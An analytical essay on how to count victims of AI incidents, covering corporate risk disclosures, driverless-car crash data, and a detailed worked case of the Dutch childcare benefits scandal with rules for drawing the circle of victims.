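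Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when somebody can penalize them for it. A person whose data leaks can complain, sue or stop using the service. The harm from disinformation is spread across the public, so it rarely gives any one person a claim. This would also explain why 42% of incidents of fraud and manipulation involved an undisclosed risk. When a deepfake advertisement on a social network cheats someone, the victim bears the loss, and US law largely shields the platform from liability.

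When companies disclose a risk, they may not mention the people it threatens. For 383 incidents involving unsafe or unreliable AI, a company had disclosed the type of risk, but in 245 of these the relevant passages named only the company as a possible victim.

Which companies have such incidents doesn't fully explain the gap. When the researchers randomly swapped risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, the expected share of social system harms disclosed in advance was 29%, but the actual share was 1%. However, the 98% in the table depends on how finely one sorts the risks. The share of social system harms that companies missed falls to 58% if disclosing any risk in the same broad domain counts, and to 33% if any warning about harm from AI counts. A general warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" can match many incidents, so the stricter comparison seems more informative.

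The study does not record whether the victims were users, so it can't directly measure the error in a user-only count. It also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Its best evidence is on misdirected effort. If managers watch the risks they report to investors, they will give very little attention to harms that affect everybody.

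### One layer per incident

Allmendinger and colleagues also record where each harm arose, using Weidinger and colleagues' three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact). The codebook allows one layer per incident, "the first layer at which harm occurred".

If an AI search tool gives the wrong closing time for a town's polling stations, some residents may lose their vote, and over the following months many others may stop trusting official election notices. The coder would record this incident at the capability layer because the harm started with a wrong answer and the codebook reserves the systemic layer for harm that exists only in aggregate. The loss of trust would therefore not appear. In the results, 1,107 incidents are at the capability layer, 472 at the second layer and 315 at the systemic layer, so 315 is a minimum count of incidents with systemic harm.

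Coders also classify only the victim whom the incident harmed most directly, so a bereaved family would not appear alongside the person who died. They assign each incident only one risk type, which determines whether it counts as disclosed. The polling station case would probably go under false or misleading information, a risk that many filings mention, so it could count as disclosed even if the company had never warned investors about damage to public trust. The study therefore probably overstates how much of the harm from these incidents companies had disclosed.

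Using one label is reasonable because the shares then add up to 100% and coders don't have to guess how far an incident's effects spread. In the study of harm to children, coders who were also asked for a population-level harm nearly always found one. A compromise would be to keep the first layer and add an optional field for later ones. The codebook already requires a quotation from the sources for every label, which would discourage guessing.

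### Driverless cars are a better case

US records of driverless-car crashes include people outside the car, and researchers can compare the results with those for human drivers. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, if the crash meets certain conditions, none of which depends on who was using the system. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, one condition is a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Others include an airbag going off, a vehicle needing a tow, and any injured person dying or going to hospital.

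Researchers usually calculate crash rates per mile driven, which is also suitable here because a robotaxi can hit a pedestrian whether or not it has a passenger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. A robotaxi passes more pedestrians per mile in a city centre than on an empty road, so good studies compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same places.

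Several of these comparisons favour Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. A later study of 56.7 million miles split crashes into 11 types, and Waymo's *New Study* says the results show better protection for pedestrians and cyclists. Another study used third-party insurance claims, which come mainly from people outside the insured vehicle, and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

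Waymo carried out or took part in much of this research, but IIHS's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). IIHS also says the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

Even when records are good, the choice of figure can mislead. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 90 crashes with other vehicles and hit 10 pedestrians, while robotaxis have 18 crashes with other vehicles and hit 5 pedestrians. Pedestrians' share of the crashes rises from 10% to 22%, although a robotaxi is half as likely to hit one. A rate can also improve while the number of victims grows. The *pragmatic classification* paper estimates that driverless cars had 9.4 incidents per million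 miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But the cars drove about 3.3 times as far in 2025, so the number of incidents nearly doubled.

Doing the same for chatbots and image generators would be hard. A crash happens at a known place and time, the injured pedestrian is usually still there when help arrives, and the law requires the company to report it. A woman depicted in a deepfake may not find out about it for months, and no company knows how many people its image generator could depict.

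### Why user counts are still useful

User counts have advantages. A company can contact its users to warn them, survey them or offer help. It knows how many users it has and how much each one uses the system, so it can calculate a rate without estimating exposure. The data also arrive within days, whereas court cases would take years and provide a much smaller sample. OpenAI, for example, could compare versions of its model and estimate that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance.

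A user-only count can also track progress accurately if harm to users and harm to outsiders change in the same proportion. If a safety update halves every kind of harm from system B, user victims fall from 10 to 5 and total victims from 410 to 205, so both counts show the same improvement even though the first leaves out most of the victims. A user-only count can therefore be used to compare successive versions of one system, as long as an update doesn't protect users at the expense of others, but not to compare A with B, because outsiders make up none of A's victims and almost all of B's.

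Companies could check how far user data can be trusted by investigating a random sample of serious cases in depth. If a chatbot company investigated 200 users in crisis and found that 60 had also seriously harmed or endangered someone else, it could publish that ratio beside the weekly figures. This method would miss most victims of an image generator, because the person who makes a deepfake is rarely in crisis and has no reason to report the harm. For image generators, the sample would have to start with the people shown in the images.

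## Where should the count stop? A worked case from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A count of victims that goes beyond a system's users needs a rule for where to stop, because almost every injury affects somebody else in turn. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good case for testing such rules. The system's users were civil servants, so a count limited to users would include no victims, and the state has had to decide, group by group, who else suffered and what to pay them.

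### What the tax authority did

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 it began using a risk model to select applications for officials to check for fraud. The model, trained on past cases, scored applications, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones without knowing what had raised their scores. Heikkilä reported in Politico in 2022 that the authorities penalised families on the mere suspicion of fraud.

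Many of these parents had made only a small mistake. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) mentions missing signatures and late payments. The authority could demand a whole year's benefit back over such an error, so some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. One mother whom Heikkilä interviewed separated from her children's father and at times had to send her son to school with a hole in his shoe. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

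Accounts differ on how much of this the algorithm caused. The University of Amsterdam (2023) attributes the false accusations to "discriminative algorithms". Amnesty mostly lists failures of people and rules, including harsh policies, rigid readings of the law, ruthless debt recovery, and authorities who did not act on warnings. The accounts are compatible, because the model helped to choose whom officials checked, while the law and the officials determined what happened to those people.

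This makes it impossible to give the algorithm a fixed percentage of the blame. Suppose 10,000 parents claim the benefit and 2,000 of them have made a small mistake. Officials can check 1,000 applications, and they ruin every family whose mistake they find. A random check would find 200 mistakes, but the model helps officials find 600, so it adds 400 ruined families. If the rules had asked parents to repay only what they were overpaid, nobody would have been ruined. Under the but-for test, the model is therefore responsible for 400 of the 600 ruined families and the rules for all 600. These add up to 1,000 because both causes were necessary for the ruin of 400 families, who are counted twice.

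The number also changes if we count the individual parents who would have escaped without the model. A random check would have picked only 60 of the 600, so the other 540 would have escaped. The total rises by only 400 because the random check would have ruined 140 other parents. In reality, officials without a model might have followed their own hunches instead of checking at random, and nobody knows how many families that would have ruined.

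### Four possible rules

The *but-for test* counts people who would not have been harmed without a particular cause. It can be applied to the algorithm alone or to the whole affair, and an AI incident record needs both results. A rule based on *foreseeability* counts people if a careful official could have expected someone in their position to suffer. A *defined relationship* rule uses a fixed list of ties to a direct victim, such as "child of". *Proof of personal harm* requires each person to show their own injury and what caused it. The International Criminal Court combines the but-for test and proof of personal harm with a test of how closely the crime and the harm are connected.

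### Parents and their partners

The Dutch finance ministry reported in its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), that 69,577 people had applied for recognition as victims by the end of 2025 and that the government had recognised 43,753 of them. Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000.

The number of recognised parents may be much too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved and internal emails and memos, reported that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not victims (summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). If that is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents are genuine victims, and the state has paid at least €600 million to parents who were not. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders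 kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that genuine victims waited longer for help as a result. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

There is also evidence of the opposite error. About 14,740 parents, a third of those recognised, had failed an initial check and were accepted only after a fuller assessment. Either the first check missed many victims or the second was too generous, and the totals cannot show which.

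A parent officials treated unjustly passes all four rules, at least for the affair as a whole. The dispute over the 20,000 is about what happened to them. It is much harder to say which parents the algorithm harmed, because the published totals don't separate parents the model selected from those who came under suspicion in some other way.

There is no separate total for current partners. Former partners who meet certain criteria receive a flat €10,000, and 5,261 of the 8,434 applicants had been paid by the end of 2025. The government was still working out further compensation for them, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Former partners pass the relationship rule, and anyone who demands tens of thousands of euros from a household can foresee that both adults will suffer. The but-for test works for shared debts but less well for the separation,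 since some couples would have parted anyway.

### Children

By the end of 2025 the ministry knew of 122,715 children who qualified for its children's scheme, and it had paid 115,368 of them. The payment is up to €10,000, depending on the child's age on 1 July 2023. Foster children and the children of partners and recognised former partners also qualify.

This rule depends only on a child's relationship to a recognised parent, so any mistake in the count of parents carries over to the count of children. The scheme includes about 2.8 children for every recognised parent. If 20,000 of those parents were not victims and had the average number of children, about 56,000 children would be in the scheme by mistake.

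The rule also doesn't measure how badly a child suffered. In its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën accepts that the affair put the education, mental health and prospects of "some" of these young people under pressure. Requiring proof of harm from the affair would identify them better, but proof is slow to obtain. It took until September 2026 for an independent examination, in a family's civil case against the state, to link the psychological problems of parents and children to the affair. The family's lawyer says it was the first such finding, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026).

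In February 2026 the ministry's position was that compensation for further losses goes through the parent and is meant for the whole family. A court in The Hague has since held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, in a case the children brought themselves. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about the ruling on 3 December. The ruling treats the children as injured in their own right, and an incident record should do the same.

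### Children in care

Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities took just over 2,000 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2022, and that almost 650 of them were still away from home at the end of June 2022. Dagblad010's *Kinderen toeslagenouders willen onderzoek naar uithuisplaatsing* (2026) reports these figures and the government's plan to apologise to the children in January 2027. The Dutch cabinet (2025) had already accepted that the government caused the children additional harm and that they should have separate recognition.

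Whether the affair caused the placements is disputed. One MP said in a Tweede Kamer debate that the Hamer commission, which investigated the placements, had found a large part of them avoidable. But when Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022, it found no sign that the affair had raised a family's chance of a child protection measure. Both findings could be true, because a placement may have been avoidable if youth services handled the family badly, whatever the tax authority had done. An average can also hide families that the debts did break up.

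Only the individual files are likely to settle the question. The government had promised to reassess them, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this was not going ahead for now. Three months later the children still didn't know the exact grounds for their removal, although researchers at the University of Groningen had been ready to investigate for years (EenVandaag, *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*, 2026). These children easily pass the relationship rule and can prove that they were taken from home, but the evidence they need for the but-for test is in files that the state has not reviewed.

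### People outside the families

Some people came under suspicion and never knew it. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Officials refused some of them a repayment plan because they were on the list, while others may not have been affected. The risk model did not create this list, so its total doesn't belong in an AI incident record. Nobody appears to have published how many parents the model flagged but officials left alone. None of these people is a relative of a victim, so the relationship rule excludes them, and people who don't know they were on a list can't prove that it harmed them.

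The minorities whom the system singled out are an even larger group. The data protection authority found that the risk model used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held second-nationality records for some 1.4 million Dutch citizens, years after it should have deleted those records. Being on file does not make someone a victim, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 individual complaints by the end of 2025, finding indirect racial discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one. People who complain are unlikely to be typical, so nobody can apply that proportion to all applicants.

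Unequal treatment is nevertheless the harm that can most confidently be traced to the algorithm. Random checks would still have ruined some families, but they would not have taken nationality into account. The compensation schemes described in the progress report have no separate payment for unequal treatment.

The widest circle is everyone who trusts the Dutch state less. This loss of trust is a community harm, and the scandal must have contributed to it, but other political crises in the same years make the baseline very uncertain. None of the four rules gives a way to convert lost trust into a number of victims.

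### Which circles does each rule admit?

The table applies the but-for test to the affair as a whole. If it applied the test only to the algorithm, almost every answer in that column would be less certain.

| Circle | But-for test | Foreseeability | Defined relationship | Proof of personal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents treated unjustly | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the starting point | Most |
| Former partners | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Some |
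| Children | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Few so far |
| Children in care | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Few until the files are open |
| People flagged without knowing it | Some | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Minorities singled out | Yes, for unequal treatment | Yes | No | Those with a ruling |
| Public trust | Probably, but unmeasurable | Yes | No | No |

Foreseeability matters when deciding whom to blame, but it is little use for limiting a count because nearly everybody's harm is foreseeable. The relationship rule is easy to apply and stops in the same place every time, but its list of relationships can be wrong. In the Dutch case, the Ministerie van Financiën lists parents, their children, former partners and next of kin. A grandmother who spent her savings on the family's rent receives nothing, and neither does a childminder who lost her customers.

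In effect, the Dutch state presumes that children and former partners suffered and pays them a fixed sum, but requires more evidence from families who claim further losses. Incident editors could likewise presume some harms and require evidence for others. They should also publish separate figures for applicants, recognised victims and payments, as the ministry does, because a single total would make NRC's findings much harder to interpret.

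### What the incident database has

The AI Incident Database has a single record of the scandal, *Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm*, which is based on six reports. It refers to thousands of families whom the benefits system falsely accused "in part due to an algorithm", which is a fair summary of the cause. The date on its page is 1 September 2018, about when the scandal became public and years after parents began losing their benefits.

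The record lists the harmed parties as "Dutch families" and the "Dutch Tax Authority", which also deployed the system. The tax authority did lose money and reputation, but the record groups it with the people it accused. "Dutch families" combines parents, partners and children, so a researcher looking for children in care would not find them. Read literally, it also omits applicants without Dutch nationality, whom the model treated as a higher risk. Minorities do appear in a classification field, which gives nation of origin, citizenship and immigrant status as the basis of the unequal treatment. Under the database's 2026 rules, an editor could replace the tag with narrower ones such as "childcare benefit claimants" and "children of benefit claimants".

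### Counting the same harm twice

Adding more circles makes double counting more likely. Most or all of the 2,000 children in care are already among the 122,715, so adding the two figures would count them twice. The ministry also has a scheme for the relatives of applicants who died, with 541 deceased applicants and 1,162 next of kin. Many of those relatives are presumably children who also qualified for the children's scheme. They may have lost a great deal themselves, but this scheme mainly pays them what the dead parent was owed.

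The same loss can also affect two people and be counted twice. The ministry gives the example of parents who lost income, so their child had to take out a student loan. If the parents lost €8,000 that would have paid for the course and the child borrowed €8,000 instead, the family is €8,000 worse off, not €16,000. The two parents and the child are still three victims, so people and money need separate totals.

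Community harm raises the same problem. If an editor records 28 people who won discrimination rulings and then records harm to minorities as a group, the second entry should cover only harm that the individual cases leave out, such as the fear of applying for a benefit.

### Long chains

The claim that the algorithm put a child in care depends on at least four links: the model led officials to the family, the officials made an unjust demand, the debt caused the household to break down, and the breakdown led to the child's removal. If an editor is 80% sure of each link, given the ones before it, their confidence in the whole chain is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The claim that the affair put the child in care doesn't depend on the first link, so their confidence in it is about 51%.

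On a "more likely than not" standard, the child would therefore be a victim of the scandal but not of the algorithm. The 80% is invented, and real confidence would vary from family to family. But the example shows why the outer circles need a confidence label, and why a count that gives every entry the same weight will be misleading. Leaving out everyone below 50% can also undercount victims. If each of 1,000 children has a 41% chance of being a victim of the algorithm, the best estimate, as with an attributable fraction, is 410 victims, though we can't identify which children they are. A count that follows the rule would include none of them.

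### Many small harms

The most difficult objection is that many trivial losses can add up to more than a few serious ones. Suppose each of 270,000 people on a blacklist spent one extra hour dealing with the tax authority. Together they would lose more time than five children would spend in care if each were away for six years, but few people would think the extra paperwork was worse.

One response is to ignore harms below some threshold. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason not to. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. After a thousand presses, all the victims are in severe pain, although each torturer can say he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together.

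In Parfit's example, a threshold applied to each button press would record nothing. Something similar could happen to a man with a foreign surname if the tax authority, his bank and the council each used a model that asked him for slightly more paperwork than his neighbours. No single request would merit an incident record, yet he might eventually give up applying for anything. Small harms that fall on the same person should therefore be added together. But Parfit's example doesn't show that a billing error costing a million customers five cents each is comparable to a grave injury, because his victims end up in agony and none of the customers do.

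Other philosophers deny that losses to different people add up in this way. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued that when five people each suffer a loss, nobody suffers a loss five times as great. He applied this even to deaths, and thought it permissible to toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five. Most people find this too extreme.

T. M. Scanlon's position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is easier to accept. In his example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. But he lets numbers matter when the harms are similarly serious. On this view, helping two children in care comes before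 helping one, and helping even one comes before preventing any number of lost hours.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross, among others, has challenged this position. Countries could save lives by lowering speed limits, but they don't, partly because millions of people would each lose a little time. Another argument proceeds by small steps. Six years in care for one child seems less bad than five years for a great many children, which seems less bad than four years for a great many more. Further steps lead eventually to one lost hour for an enormous number of people. Anyone who accepts each step, and accepts that "worse than" carries over from one to the next, has to accept that enough lost hours are worse than one child's six years in care. Scanlon's supporters have to reject either one of the steps or the assumption that connects them, and neither is easy to reject.

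### Keeping the columns apart

An incident record can leave this dispute open by giving the number of people at each level of severity without a grand total. Readers who agree with Scanlon can then look first at the most severe harms, and readers who agree with Norcross can apply their own weights.

The drawback is that separate columns often don't give regulators the ranking of incidents they want. If one incident has more victims than another at every level of severity, it is clearly worse. If it has more grave injuries but fewer slight ones, somebody has to decide which matters more. A single score also depends on that decision, usually through a weighting that few readers check. A regulator that needs a ranking can publish its weights so that others can see whether different weights would change the order.

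Severity needs its own column because payments are a poor measure of it. About 61% of the recognised parents were awarded no more than the €30,000 minimum, so a family that briefly lost a small sum may have received as much as one that lost far more. Status also needs its own column. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government doesn't expect to complete financial redress by its target of the end of 2027, and 8,703 objections were open at the end of 2025.

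A fuller record of the Dutch case could begin with these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Risk model that selected childcare benefit applications for checks, in use from 2013 |
| What happened | Officials wrongly accused parents of fraud and reclaimed their benefits |
| AI's part | Helped to choose whom officials checked; law and officials set the consequences |
| Became public | 2018 |
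| Harm ended | Continuing |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |

The second part would list the people. Figures are for the end of 2025 unless the row gives another date. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The first confidence column shows how sure an editor could be that the affair caused the harm, and the second shows how sure they could be that the algorithm in particular did.

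| Circle | Number | Severity | Confidence: affair | Confidence: algorithm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 43,753 recognised; under 24,000 if NRC is right | Stress and debt, up to financial ruin | High for genuine cases; at least 20,000 disputed | Medium for the group, low for any one parent | 43,301 paid; further claims open |
| Former partners | 5,261 paid | Debt, separation | Medium | Low | Further compensation undecided |
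| Children | 122,715 known | Slight to severe | Medium; high in a few examined cases | Low | 115,368 paid; state held liable to one family's children in November 2026 |
| Children in care, included in the row above | Just over 2,000, from 2015 to 2022 | Grave | Disputed | Low | Apology planned for January 2027; files not reassessed |
| Next of kin of applicants who died | 1,162, many probably also in the children's row | Varies | Medium | Low | 305 have a final decision |
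| People flagged without knowing it | Unknown | None to moderate | Low | Unknown | Unidentified |
| Applicants singled out by nationality | Unknown; 28 rulings of discrimination | Unequal treatment, sometimes leading to ruin | High | High for the group | Individual complaints only |
| Public trust | No number | Community harm | Medium | Low | Continuing and unmeasured |
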